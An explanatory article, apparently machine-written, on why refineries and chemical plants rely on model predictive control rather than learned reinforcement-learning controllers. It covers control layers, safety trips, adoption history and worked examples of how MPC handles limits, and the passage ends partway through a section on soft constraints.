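# Why process industries trust model predictive control over learned policies

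## How a process plant is controlled

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps industrial processes, such as oil refining and bulk chemical production, at the conditions their owners want. A refinery runs day and night, and its temperatures, pressures, liquid levels and flows drift unless corrected. Automatic controllers make most of the corrections by opening and closing valves. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their chosen values, called setpoints.

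The harder part of controlling a process plant is coordinating many valves at once. Refineries and petrochemical plants have used model predictive control (MPC) for this for decades. Researchers can now train a neural network to do the same work, yet few plants use one to run their equipment. To judge that choice, one needs to know something about what such a controller is allowed to adjust and what shuts the equipment down if the controller goes wrong. A single distillation column illustrates nearly all of this.

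### One column and its variables

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. In *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control*, Skogestad uses the example of methanol and water, where methanol is the valuable product and may contain at most 2% water. The mixture enters partway up a tall vessel fitted with trays. A heat exchanger called the reboiler boils the liquid that collects at the bottom, and the vapour rises from tray to tray. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid, which runs into a drum. Part of that liquid returns to the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as the top product, or distillate. On every tray, the rising vapour meets the falling liquid. Methanol boils more easily, so it tends to move into the vapour while water tends to move into the liquid, and as a result nearly pure methanol leaves at the top and nearly pure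 water at the bottom.

An operator follows all this on screens in a control room. A University at Buffalo lecture lists the five quantities that engineers most commonly control: the compositions of the top and bottom products, the liquid levels in the base and the drum, and the pressure. These are controlled variables (CVs), measured quantities to be held at a target or within limits. Skogestad lists five flows that can be adjusted to influence them: the reflux, the vapour boiled up from the base, the two product flows, and the vapour going to the condenser. These are the manipulated variables (MVs). In practice, the heat input to the reboiler sets the boilup, and the cooling in the condenser sets the overhead vapour flow.

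The feed's flow, composition and temperature usually depend on the upstream unit, so the controller can measure some of them but cannot adjust any. A measured influence that the controller cannot adjust is called a disturbance variable (DV). Whether a variable is an MV or a DV depends on its role. Skogestad points out that when a column makes product on demand, the feed rate becomes an MV and one of the product flows becomes the disturbance. Other disturbances, such as changes in steam supply pressure, may go unmeasured.

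Customers pay for purity, which is awkward to measure because the typical instrument, a gas chromatograph, reports with a long delay. Most columns therefore also control the temperature at some point inside, because the temperature on a tray indicates the composition there. Skogestad argues that this loop is nearly indispensable, since the composition inside a column still drifts when the levels and pressure are steady. He compares the column to a tank with the light component, such as methanol, above the heavy one, such as water. If the boundary between them moves far enough, water leaves at the top or methanol at the bottom.

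The material balance also limits every controller. If the column sends out more distillate than there is methanol in the feed, the excess must be water. The Chemical Engineer's *Practical Process Control 24* therefore treats the ratio of distillate to feed as critical. It adds that the right ratio is not enough without sufficient separation, which takes a lot of energy.

### From seconds to days

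The layer nearest the equipment consists of PID controllers, each of which holds one measurement at its setpoint by moving one valve. PID stands for the three terms the controller adds together: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time (the integral), and one to how fast the error is changing (the derivative). Skogestad traces these controllers to control problems in the 1920s and 1930s. Plants originally had one operator for each valve. The first automatic controllers switched on and off, which made the process oscillate. Proportional controllers avoided the oscillation but settled slightly off target, and the integral term removed that offset. Taylor Instrument Company introduced the first general-purpose three-term controller in 1939. Most controllers in the chemical industry are still PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with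 Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). They now run about once a second in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also drive the operators' screens.

Even at this level the loops affect one another. Skogestad gives the example of a distillation column in which 10 moles of vapour rise per second, 9.5 return as reflux and 0.5 leave as distillate. If the vapour falls to 9, the level controller on the drum shuts off the distillate completely, but the reflux still removes 9.5, so the drum slowly empties. A temperature loop that adjusts the reflux corrects this. Less vapour makes the trays cooler, so the loop cuts the reflux and the drum level recovers.

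The next layer up, called advanced process control (APC), revises the setpoints of the PID loops about once a minute. Once the levels, the pressure and one temperature have their own loops, two setpoints remain for controlling purity, typically those for temperature and reflux, and each affects both products. More reflux makes the top product purer but carries methanol down towards the bottom, while more boilup does roughly the reverse. Separate controllers for the two purities keep disturbing each other, which is one reason engineers prefer a single controller for both.

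MPC is such a controller. It uses an explicit model to predict the plant's behavior and optimizes future moves within stated limits. As *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes, the controller computes a sequence of future MV adjustments at each interval, sends only the first to the plant, and starts again at the next interval with fresh measurements. On the column, a rise in feed flow enters the prediction as a DV, so the controller can increase the heat before the bottom product goes off specification.

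A learned policy could occupy the same position. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to control moves. Engineers train it in advance, often by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the policy tries moves, usually on a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each result. The training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total reward. In service, the policy computes the next setpoints directly from the column's temperatures, levels and flows, without solving an optimization problem. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) places machine learning either here, as a substitute for MPC, or one layer higher, as a substitute for the economic optimizer.

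That optimizer finds the steady operating conditions that earn the most at current prices. In the hierarchy that Qin and Badgwell describe, an optimizer for the whole plant runs daily and one for each unit runs hourly, and each passes its results down as targets. In practice, Skogestad writes, industry usually has no optimization layer, so people choose the economic setpoints by hand or engineers build the choice into the control layer. *Supervisory control and TPM*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), adds that manual control is still common and that MPC, though established in refining and petrochemicals, is much rarer overall than people expected around 1990. The industry's trust in MPC is therefore mainly that of refineries and petrochemical plants. Elsewhere the main tool is advanced regulatory control, which joins PID loops with simple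 elements, such as one that keeps two flows in a fixed ratio.

The layers can work without interfering with each other because they run at different speeds. After MPC changes a temperature setpoint, the temperature must have time to reach it before MPC changes it again. A simple loop completes 63% of a step change in one time constant (the standard measure of its speed) and 98% in four. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore that each layer should be at least four times slower than the one beneath it, and preferably ten. At a ratio of about three or less, the layers start to interact and resonate. The rule also applies to a neural network in the middle layer, since it too mostly changes setpoints and leaves the valves to the PID loops.

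### Alarms, trips and relief valves

Plants install process control systems mainly for economic reasons, according to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In a risk assessment, HSE counts a control system failure among the events that start an accident and gives the system no credit as a safeguard. A plant's owner also may not claim a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running.

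Protection comes from other equipment and from people. Suppose the column's condenser loses its cooling water. The reboiler keeps making vapour, nothing condenses it, and the pressure climbs beyond what the pressure loop can correct. An alarm sounds first. In *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, the safety engineer Foord describes the usual design assumption that this early alarm gives the operator time to act and keep production going, for instance by cutting the heat. If the operator doesn't act, an automatic shutdown, or trip, follows.

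Operators fail fairly often. HSE typically assumes one failure in ten demands for a well-designed system, and says exceptional care may reduce that to one in a hundred at best. Many control rooms make the task harder than necessary. An industry guide that Foord cites sets targets of less than one alarm every five minutes on average, and fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset. He reports that many sites miss these targets, and describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, half of them marked top priority.

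The safety instrumented system performs the trip. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines this system as a "separate and independent" combination of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves. On the column, a dedicated pressure sensor would close a dedicated valve and stop the steam to the reboiler, regardless of what the DCS or the MPC was doing. *Basic Process Control System*, from the equipment users' association EEMUA, makes the same distinction by defining the ordinary control system as one that performs no safety function with a rated level of integrity.

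If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens. It is typically a spring-loaded mechanical device and needs no computer to open. The vapour goes to a flare or a scrubber, for example. Relief valves fail too. Foord cites evidence that 4% do not operate as required, and HSE's *Relief systems / vent systems* calls for regular checks of the pressure at which they open, particularly in corrosive surroundings.

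### Why the profit lies at the limits

Some of the column's limits protect equipment and people, and others keep the product within the specifications in a sales contract. In AIChE's glossary, safe upper and lower limits refer to equipment design, not product quality. In normal service, a controller works mostly against quality and capacity limits, inside the range that the safety trips enforce. The economic gains also come from operating in this range.

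Skogestad writes the cost of running a two-product column as

J = p_F F − p_D D − p_B B + p_V V

where F, D and B are the flows of feed, distillate and bottom product, V is the boilup, and each p is a price (p_V covers both heating and cooling). The aim is to make J as small as possible without breaking a limit. One limit always binds. Water that leaves in the methanol sells at the price of methanol, so the best water content is the full 2% that the specification allows; anything purer gives product away.

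The best purity for the bottom product depends on the price of energy. If energy is expensive, the bottom product should also sit at its purity limit, because extra purity takes more steam. If energy is very cheap, it pays to boil harder and recover more methanol until the column runs out of capacity. Over a range of prices in between, the best boilup is a compromise and no second limit binds. That is why Qin and Badgwell write only that the economic operating point of a typical unit "often" lies at the intersection of constraints.

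The capacity limit is usually flooding. Jim Riggs explains on the website Control Guru that in columns at low and moderate pressure, vapour above about 80% of the flooding rate starts to blow droplets up to the tray above, which undoes some of the separation. At 100%, adding more vapour makes the separation worse. The controller's moves also lose some of their effect on purity as the vapour rate approaches flooding, so the column behaves differently near this limit than in the middle of its range.

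No controller holds purity exactly constant, so the setpoint has to stay far enough from the limit to allow for the variation. Engineers call that distance back-off. Suppose a column makes 100 tonnes of methanol product a day, the limit on water content is 2%, and the water content varies by half a percentage point either way. The operator has to aim for 1.5%. If the variation is halved, the target can move to 1.75%. The same amount of methanol then makes about a quarter of a tonne more product a day, or about 90 tonnes a year, and the separation takes less energy.

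The French engineer Jacques Richalet and his colleagues made this argument for MPC in the 1970s, as Qin and Badgwell recount. They argued that steadier control brings little benefit by itself, and that the benefit comes from then moving the setpoint closer to the constraint. Their early applications reportedly earned $150,000 a year on one refinery column by increasing the flow of light product, and saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns in a PVC plant. Operating closer to the constraint also leaves the controller less room for error.

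### Three kinds of authority

A computer can have three kinds of authority over the column. In the mildest, advisory mode, the program recommends a change, such as a lower temperature setpoint, and a person decides whether to enter it. HSE describes expert systems as normally support tools for operators, and wants any "learning system for direct process control" treated as novel, with an adequate assessment of the risks. That text is old enough that parts of the main safety standard it cites were still drafts, so it is weak evidence of what counts as novel today.

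A controller with more authority moves setpoints within limits and in closed loop, meaning that its moves go to the plant without a person entering them. Engineers set how far it may push each MV, the PID loops carry out the moves, and the operator can switch it off. MPC normally works this way, as does the AI supervisor in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), an experiment on a simulated chemical plant. Interlocks halt that plant if the reactor passes 175 °C or 3,000 kPa, ordinary PI loops (PID without the derivative term) act every 36 seconds, and the supervisor may only switch on either of two additional parts of the control scheme. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a commercial DCS with support for "AI control", on sale since 19 November 2026.

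Safety instrumented systems and relief valves have the most critical role in a plant's control because they are the last protection and must work when everything else has failed. MPC does not have this role, so a learned policy that replaced it would not have it either.

The dispute over learned policies is almost entirely about the authority to move setpoints within limits, because a person can refuse advice and the last protection stays in separate hardware whichever controller the plant chooses. Even with that protection, a controller can stay within its limits and still waste steam for months, or drive the column towards a trip far more often than planned. Engineers design the protection for a certain number of demands, so HSE asks owners to prevent excess demands even where the control system has no safety role.

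## How MPC spread, and why learned controllers have not

Refineries had used MPC to move setpoints for years before most academics took it up. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version, dynamic matrix control (DMC), in 1973 but did not present it at a conference until 1979. Richalet's group had described its own version in 1976, with software called IDCOM (for Identification and Command). The principle came from earlier work. Propoi described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus set out essentially the routine that MPC now follows. The companies made this routine work on operating units.

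Richalet's group chose processes with several interacting variables and limits. Besides the refinery column and the PVC plant, they controlled a power station's steam generator, whose response slowed as the load fell, so they varied how often the controller ran. Shell's engineers began with a furnace temperature, where DMC handled changes in inlet temperature better than a conventional PID scheme. By 1980 there were four DMC applications on catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into lighter products, and two more under way. Those repeat installations are better evidence of value than the savings Richalet's group reported, because the group was assessing its own work.

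### Why LQG failed in process plants

Control theory already had an elegant answer to the problem of many interacting variables. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, which grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work in the early 1960s, assumes a linear plant with random disturbances and measurement noise that follow a bell curve. It looks for the inputs that minimize the expected value of

J = Σ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu)

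summed over future time steps. Here x is the distance of the plant's state from its target (on the column, the temperatures and compositions), u is the distance of the inputs from theirs, and Q and R are weights that the engineer picks. The solution has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state, x̂, from the measurements, and the controller then applies

u = −K x̂

where K is a set of gains that the engineer can calculate in advance. If the model is perfect, this controller is provably stable for any reasonable linear plant. LQG may have thousands of applications in other fields, yet Qin and Badgwell report that it had little impact in the process industries.

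One reason is that the LQG formula, −K x̂, cannot include limits. When the column approaches flooding, the formula still sets the boilup from the state estimate, and someone has to add separate logic to hold the boilup back. That is a serious gap in an industry that makes its money by running units close to their limits. Process units are also nonlinear, and their behavior shifts as catalysts age and operating conditions change, so any model of them is partly wrong. Some units needed weights that changed over time, or extra logic for different operating modes, which LQG could not easily express.

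Good models were also expensive to build. *Industry engagement with control research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that flight control engineers can start from the equations of motion, while most process engineers have to work from test data. Each process unit is different, so deriving a model from physics and chemistry is rarely worth the expense. MPC's developers instead built tools that fitted a model to plant tests. For example, an engineer makes a step change in the reflux, records how the tray temperature responds, and uses that response to start building a DMC model.

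Qin and Badgwell suspect that culture mattered more than any of this. The technicians and engineers who maintained plant controls had either never come across LQG or thought it impractical. The same people had to be persuaded to use MPC, but they would at least have recognised a plot of a temperature responding to a step change.

LQG's failure is relevant to learned policies because both kinds of controller are optimized in advance and only evaluate a fixed function when running. The parallel isn't perfect, since the earliest DMC, which ignored constraints, also used a stored set of gains. LQG also had the kind of stability proof that critics now want from RL. The MPC products on sale in 1999 generally lacked one, so engineers tested their tuning in long simulations. Practitioners didn't see stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know which variables to use, when a model was good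 enough to stop testing the plant, and how to estimate the benefits. A stability proof for a neural network would therefore probably not be enough to persuade a refinery to install one.

### What the vendors had installed by 1999

Qin and Badgwell began collecting figures from MPC vendors in mid-1999. The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, about twice as many as in 1995, and 67% of those they classified by industry were in refining. The total is only a rough guide because each vendor decided for itself what counted as an application. The largest, on an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, while others had a single variable. The total undercounts installations because it leaves out controllers that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont built with licensed software, but it may also include some that operators later switched off.

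The economics suited this kind of spread. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the impact of PID control is mainly technical, and significant economic impact usually requires advanced control. Samad and colleagues add that a single reactor's production may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year. At that scale, a company can pay for a controller designed for one reactor and an engineer on site to keep it working well.

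Customers were much slower to buy nonlinear MPC, which made up only 93 of the applications, about 2%. In a nonlinear model, the effect of a move can depend on where the plant is operating, as it does on a column close to flooding. Some vendors were already using neural networks for such models. Refining had only 13 of the 93 applications, while chemicals had 22 and polymers 21. This can be explained without distrust, because linear models work well in most refinery applications, as Samad and colleagues note, and a nonlinear model takes more test data to build and more computation to run.

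Adaptive MPC, which updates its own model while running, had reached the market in only two products. Qin and Badgwell saw a strong market incentive for it and attributed the shortage to the difficulty of adaptive control in the real world. They did not expect that to change soon without a theoretical breakthrough. Yet self-tuning PID controllers had sold very well, so customers did not object to self-adjustment in general. One plausible reason for the difference is that a badly tuned PID loop upsets one valve, while a bad model in an MPC can upset every variable it controls.

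### How widely plants use each now

The International Federation of Automatic Control, a worldwide association of control engineers, surveyed its Industry Committee in March 2018, and 66 of the 77 members replied. Samad and colleagues report the share of respondents who thought each technology had a high impact in practice. The gap between MPC and the other technologies was widest among the 34 respondents with a process-industry background.

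| Technology | High impact, all respondents | High impact, process industry | Low or no impact, process industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 62% | 59% | 9% |
| Robust control (designed to tolerate a stated model error) | 26% | 9% | 44% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 9% | 56% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 9% | 50% |

These ratings are committee members' opinions, not counts of running controllers, and RL had no separate entry in the list. Still, process engineers rated the three technologies at the bottom, which Samad and colleagues call the "crown jewels" of control theory, far below a method that came out of industry. The pattern in the 1999 figures had lasted almost twenty years.

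The best evidence of how far RL has spread is the research literature. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) calls its use on physical systems "sparse". Most of the physical tests it covers involved tuning PID controllers or handling a few variables, and the most common equipment was a set of connected water tanks. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) covers 62 studies selected from two databases. About half dealt with process control, and most of the 62 went no further than simulation.

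Reviews of papers will miss some industrial projects, because companies have little reason to publish them. ENEOS Materials in Japan, for example, has used a learned controller on a distillation column since 2022. Advertising, however, can overstate the use of AI. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Jonathan Alexander of the chemical company Albemarle says that vendors feel pressure to relabel existing products as AI so they don't miss out on the money going to AI projects. A plant that reports using "AI" for control may therefore have the same MPC as before. Even with a generous allowance for unpublished projects, RL has far fewer applications than the thousands MPC had in 1999.

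### Why practitioners hold back on RL

Some of the objections concern safety. Lawrence and colleagues describe RL's handling of constraints as immature, especially for limits on the plant's state, such as a maximum temperature, rather than limits on the valves. They also list closed-loop stability among the pressing concerns. Paz Ramos and Busboom want algorithms whose behavior engineers can verify and components that operators can interpret. These objections are about missing guarantees. Learned controllers have run so few plants that there is little record of either harm or safe operation.

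*A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), a talk at an AIChE meeting, proposed that any industrial control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. An offset-free controller brings the measurement all the way to the setpoint, and a nominally stable one is stable when its model is correct. The talk concluded that deep RL (RL with neural networks of many layers) is unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but might help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather. This is a forecast by practitioners, and much of the MPC of 1999 would have failed their requirement of nominal stability. People in the field had also worked on RL themselves. The talk cites a 2021 patent on tuning PID controllers with deep RL, whose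 inventors include Badgwell, the co-author of the MPC survey.

Training time is a more concrete obstacle. Nian, Liu and Huang (2020) estimate in *A review On reinforcement learning* that a complex system may need hundreds of thousands of steps before the policy is close to optimal. At one step a minute, 300,000 steps would take about seven months, and the column would make unsellable product for much of that time. Training therefore has to start on a simulator, whose accuracy largely determines how good the policy will be.

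MPC needs a model too, and Paz Ramos and Busboom remark that these models are often expensive to maintain. But a linear model only has to be roughly accurate near the conditions where the plant runs. An RL policy explores much more widely during training, so its simulator has to be accurate over a wider range of conditions. *A practically implementable reinforcement learning‐based process controller design* uses the calculations of an industrial MPC to try to avoid a "practically impossible number" of interactions with the plant. This could save a lot of time, but only at a plant that already has MPC.

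Skills and support are another obstacle. Lawrence and colleagues note that deep RL takes extra engineering and software work, needs extensive tuning, and gives noticeably different results from one implementation to another. A process safety survey covered in Industrial News' *AI adoption rises as process safety pressures deepen* found that one in three organisations had no in-house AI expertise. Companies that used outside providers for process safety management reported more AI adoption (52%, against 29% for in-house programmes), which suggests that plants can buy in some of the expertise they lack. The survey covered safety management in general, so it is only indirect evidence about control. Qin and Badgwell advised MPC buyers to give heavy weight to a vendor's experience with the particular process, and few RL vendors probably have much of that experience yet.

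Finally, the gain over a working MPC may be small. Nian and colleagues don't expect a policy trained on a simulator to outperform an MPC that uses the same simulator as its model, provided the MPC finds the best solution at each step. But most real MPCs use simplified linear models, and they look only a limited distance ahead, so a policy trained on a detailed nonlinear simulator could in principle do better.

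RL's other main attraction is speed, because nearly all the computation happens before the controller goes into service. Nian and colleagues see this as an advantage for large problems with a lot of uncertainty, where solving an optimization at every step may take too long. Speed matters less in a typical refinery, where the controller has about a minute to compute each move.

Vendors claim larger gains. Imubit, which sells AI optimization to process plants, says that when conditions are favorable, throughput and energy use can improve by anything from a few percent to a little over 10%. If a reactor makes $50 million of product a year, even 2% more throughput would be worth $1 million in sales. But these gains favor RL over MPC only if they are measured against a well-maintained MPC. A plant that previously ran on PID loops and manual setpoints might have got much of the same gain by installing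 MPC.

### Whether incumbency explains the difference

Perhaps plants don't much distrust learned controllers, and MPC was simply installed first. Samad and colleagues observe that industry rarely designs a system from scratch. A process plant can run for decades, and anything new has to work with the equipment, software and operator screens already there. A refinery manager could have complete confidence in an RL controller and still see no reason to replace an MPC that works. RL also faces stronger competition than MPC did. MPC had to beat PID loops joined by improvised logic, whereas RL has to beat MPC, which has already moved the setpoints close to the limits and captured most of the profit available from doing so. Control Global's *Optimizing process control education and application* advises choosing between PID and MPC by starting from the simplest solution that meets the requirements.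 By that rule, a plant with a satisfactory MPC has no reason to consider a more complex controller.

Evidence from industries with little MPC suggests that its head start is not the main reason learned controllers have not spread. MPC is uncommon outside refining and petrochemicals. If its head start were the main obstacle, learned controllers should be doing well in the many plants without it. Paz Ramos and Busboom found RL research on steel, food and mining, but they report that mining still lacks large-scale tests in operation and that food producers struggle to get rich enough data. This evidence is not decisive, because a food plant may have no MPC for reasons that would also hinder RL, such as having few sensors and no control engineer.

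Incumbency also does not easily explain the slow uptake of nonlinear and adaptive MPC. Established MPC vendors sold some of these products and could offer them to existing MPC customers. Sales were still low, so something else must have held the products back, such as the cost of the models, the difficulty of making adaptation work or the small extra benefit. All of these apply to RL as well.

Process plants have also been fairly open to new controllers. Samad and colleagues note that refineries and paper mills run MPC, while commercial aircraft still fly on PID loops, partly because certification takes so long. Engineers can retune a reactor's controller on site, whereas a fault in a car's controller means a recall. MPC itself replaced an established type of controller, and its installations doubled in four years once the benefits were visible.

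Incumbency probably explains most of why refineries with a working MPC keep it, mainly because little extra profit is left to gain. It explains much less about the rest of the process industries, where the cost of data and simulators and the shortage of skilled people look like bigger obstacles. The effect of distrust is harder to judge because the reviews list barriers without measuring how many projects each one stopped. Distrust is also partly a result of incumbency. MPC has decades of operating experience because plants installed it first, and RL can't build a similar record until plants install it too. If this reading is right, learned controllers should succeed first on units that MPC handles badly or has never controlled, at companies that already have a good simulator.

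## How MPC computes a move and respects limits

Engineers enter the plant's limits as numbers into the optimization problem that an MPC controller solves about once a minute. Much of the case for MPC over a learned policy rests on how the controller handles those limits, especially when the plant cannot meet all of them.

The distillation column, reduced to one adjustable flow, is enough to show this. Let u be the feed rate and y the pressure drop across the trays, which rises as the column approaches flooding, both in arbitrary units. Suppose that from one minute to the next

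y(next) = 0.8y + 0.4u + d

where d is a disturbance, normally zero, such as a lighter feed that produces more vapour. The pressure drop should stay at or below 10. The feed can run anywhere from 0 to 6 but may change by at most 1 a minute, and more feed earns more profit.

If u and d stay constant, y settles at 2u + 5d. When d is zero, the pressure drop reaches the flooding limit of 10 at a feed of 5, which is less than the pump can deliver. The column is therefore most profitable at u = 5 and y = 10.

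### One execution, from measurement to move

In a typical cycle, as Qin and Badgwell describe it, the controller estimates where the process is heading, calculates where it should settle, and then plans how to get it there. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (2015) likewise presents the basic algorithm as three optimization problems solved in sequence. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou write in *MPC: Current Practice and Challenges* (2009) that the cycle usually repeats every 30 seconds to two minutes.

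The controller first reads the MVs, CVs and DVs, each with a flag that shows whether the signal is good, and determines which it can use. If a PID loop has fully opened its valve, the controller may move that loop's setpoint in only one direction. Many controllers also treat valve positions as extra CVs and keep them away from fully open or fully shut. As Darby and colleagues explain, a loop with a saturated valve loses control of its own variable, and the MPC's model becomes wrong for every CV that depends on that loop.

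Next, the controller compares the latest measurement with the value its model predicted. Most products use the difference in the simplest possible way:

b = y(measured) − y(predicted)

They add this bias, b, to all future predictions, which amounts to assuming that the error will stay the same.

Suppose the lighter feed arrives, so that d = 1, and the column has no sensor for it. The model predicts 10, the instrument reads 11, and b is 1. The controller now predicts that y will settle at 2u + 1 and sets a target feed of 4.5. This is much too high, because the column will actually settle at 2u + 5. Over the next three minutes b grows to 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95, and the target falls to 4.1, 3.78 and 3.52 on its way to the correct value of 2.5. Qin and Badgwell criticise the method for this sluggishness. A Kalman filter whose model includes d would compare 11 with 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 10, attribute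 the difference to d, and give the right target after one noise-free measurement. Only two of the products in the 1999 survey used Kalman filters.

The bias correction handles a wrong model better. Suppose the real pressure drop eventually rises by 2.5 for each unit of feed, but the model uses 2. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the controller waits for the column to settle between moves and has no limit on move size. At u = 5 the column settles at 12.5, so b is 2.5 and the next target is 3.75. The column then settles at 9.375, b falls to 1.875, and the target becomes 4.06. The sequence converges on u = 4 and y = 10, which is the limit, even though the model is still wrong.

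This tolerance ends when the real effect of the feed is more than twice the effect in the model. Each correction then overshoots by more than the previous one, and the swings grow. A controller that made only half of each correction would tolerate an effect up to four times the model's, but it would respond more slowly. Commercial products get a similar benefit from move suppression, a penalty on the size of each move.

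### Choosing where to settle

Now give the column an analyser that detects the lighter feed, so that d enters the calculation as a DV and the controller can act before the pressure drop changes. Before planning any moves, it finds the best steady state:

maximize u, subject to 2u + 5d ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 6

With d = 1 the answer is u = 2.5. This is a linear program, meaning the objective and the limits are all straight-line functions. It always has a solution at a corner where limits meet, which suits an industry where running at such a corner is often most profitable. But every error in the estimates moves the corner. If the reading of d changes by 0.1, the target feed changes by 0.25. Several products therefore use a quadratic objective for this step, which makes the targets steadier.

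Controllers with many variables have a more serious problem. Suppose one unit of extra heat warms two neighbouring trays by 1 degree each, while one unit of extra reflux cools the first by 1 degree and the second by 0.98. To warm the second tray by 1 degree and leave the first unchanged, the controller would have to add 50 units of heat and 50 of reflux. If the true figure is 1 instead of 0.98, no combination of heat and reflux can change one tray's temperature without changing the other's, although the model implies that the column allows it.

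Darby and colleagues warn that target selection may exploit such fictitious freedom, causing the plant to cycle or become unstable, and that the danger grows with controller size. Engineers can search the model for these combinations beforehand, or the software can discard them automatically. Darby and colleagues find neither method fully satisfactory, because the first takes a lot of time and the second can have unexpected effects. The target step also remains hard to follow in practice. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues (2022) treat special displays as necessary for engineers to diagnose its results.

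### The moves as a quadratic program

With a target chosen, the controller plans the moves. In the general form that Qin and Badgwell give, reduced here to one MV and one CV, it minimizes

J = Σ [Q(yⱼ − rⱼ)² + Tεⱼ²] + Σ [R(uⱼ − u*)² + S(Δuⱼ)²]

subject to

yⱼ₊₁ = 0.8yⱼ + 0.4uⱼ + d

yⱼ ≤ 10 + εⱼ, with εⱼ ≥ 0

0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 6 and −1 ≤ Δuⱼ ≤ 1

The subscript j counts minutes from now. The first sum runs from j = 1 to P, the prediction horizon, and the second from j = 0 to M − 1, where M is the number of moves the controller plans. After the last planned move, u stays constant. The other symbols are:

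- yⱼ is the predicted pressure drop and rⱼ is the value wanted at that time.
- εⱼ, called a slack variable, is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit of 10.
- uⱼ is the planned feed, u* is the target feed from the previous step, and Δuⱼ is the change in feed from one minute to the next.
- Q, T, R and S are weights that the engineer chooses. They set the cost of missing the wanted value, exceeding the limit, staying away from the target feed and moving the feed quickly.

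In a controller with many variables, y and u become lists and the weights become matrices. A CV often has an acceptable range instead of a single target, and Q then has no effect while the prediction stays within that range.

Engineers usually make P long enough for all the planned moves to take full effect. In the example, 99% of the effect of a change in feed has appeared in the pressure drop after about 20 minutes. Early researchers lacked the computing power for such a long horizon. Nikolaou recounts in *Model Predictive Controllers* that Rafal and Stevens controlled a distillation column in 1968 with a horizon of one step, although they knew that the best single step might not be part of the best overall path.

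The problem is a quadratic program (QP), meaning that its objective contains squares and its limits are linear. It has this form because each prediction is a weighted sum of the planned inputs. Two minutes ahead, for instance,

y₂ = 0.64y₀ + 0.32u₀ + 0.4u₁ + 1.8d

The first and last terms are already fixed, and the controller can choose only u₀ and u₁. Limits on y₂ are therefore linear limits on the planned feeds.

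The first version of DMC did not include limits in its calculation. Shell's engineers then patched the program so that when a planned input came close to its limit, it added an equation to push the input back. In 1983 Cutler, Morshedi and Haydel presented QDMC, which includes input and output limits explicitly in a QP. García and Morshedi later described its use on a pyrolysis furnace, where it adjusted the fuel gas pressure at three burners to control temperatures at three points. They reported good results at Shell on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs.

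A QP of this kind is convex. Any blend of two plans that are within the limits is also within them, and J is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest region. So if a solver finds a plan that no small change within the limits improves, no other allowed plan is better. With a penalty on every move, the best plan is also unique, so rerunning the calculation with the same data gives the same answer. If no plan meets the limits, a standard solver can establish that. Problems with nonlinear models generally lack these properties, because J can have several separate low points and the result may depend on where the search starts.

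Convexity does not help the engineer choose the weights in J, which penalizes flooding, lost feed and rapid movement. Qin and Badgwell note that in large problems it is hard to translate what the plant needs into consistent weights. One product, HIECON, avoids part of this difficulty by optimizing the CVs first and then using any remaining freedom to improve the MVs.

### When no plan meets every limit

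A hard constraint on an input usually describes a physical limit of the equipment. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) point out in *Model Predictive Control* that the physical system enforces such a limit even if the controller ignores it. For example, a valve cannot open beyond fully open. Limits on outputs mostly describe desired behavior, and a disturbance can make them impossible to meet.

The column shows how quickly this happens. It is steady at u = 5 and y = 10 when d becomes 1. The controller detects the change at once and cuts the feed as fast as its limits allow, to 4, 3, 2 and 1. The pressure drop still rises to 10.6 and 10.68 before falling to 10.34 and 9.68. No permitted plan gives less than 10.6 in the first minute, so if 10 is a hard limit, the QP has no solution and the software has no move to send when one is most needed.

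A soft limit solves this, because εⱼ can be as large as necessary. The controller now compares plans by how far and for how long they exceed the limit:

| Planned feed | Predicted pressure drop | Sum of squared excesses |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 10.60, 10.68, 10.54, 10.44, 10.35 | 1.64 |
| 4, 3, 2, 2, 2.5 | 10.60, 10.68, 10.34, 10.08, 10.06 | 0.96 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 2 | 10.60, 10.68, 10.34, 9.68, 9.54 | 0.94 |

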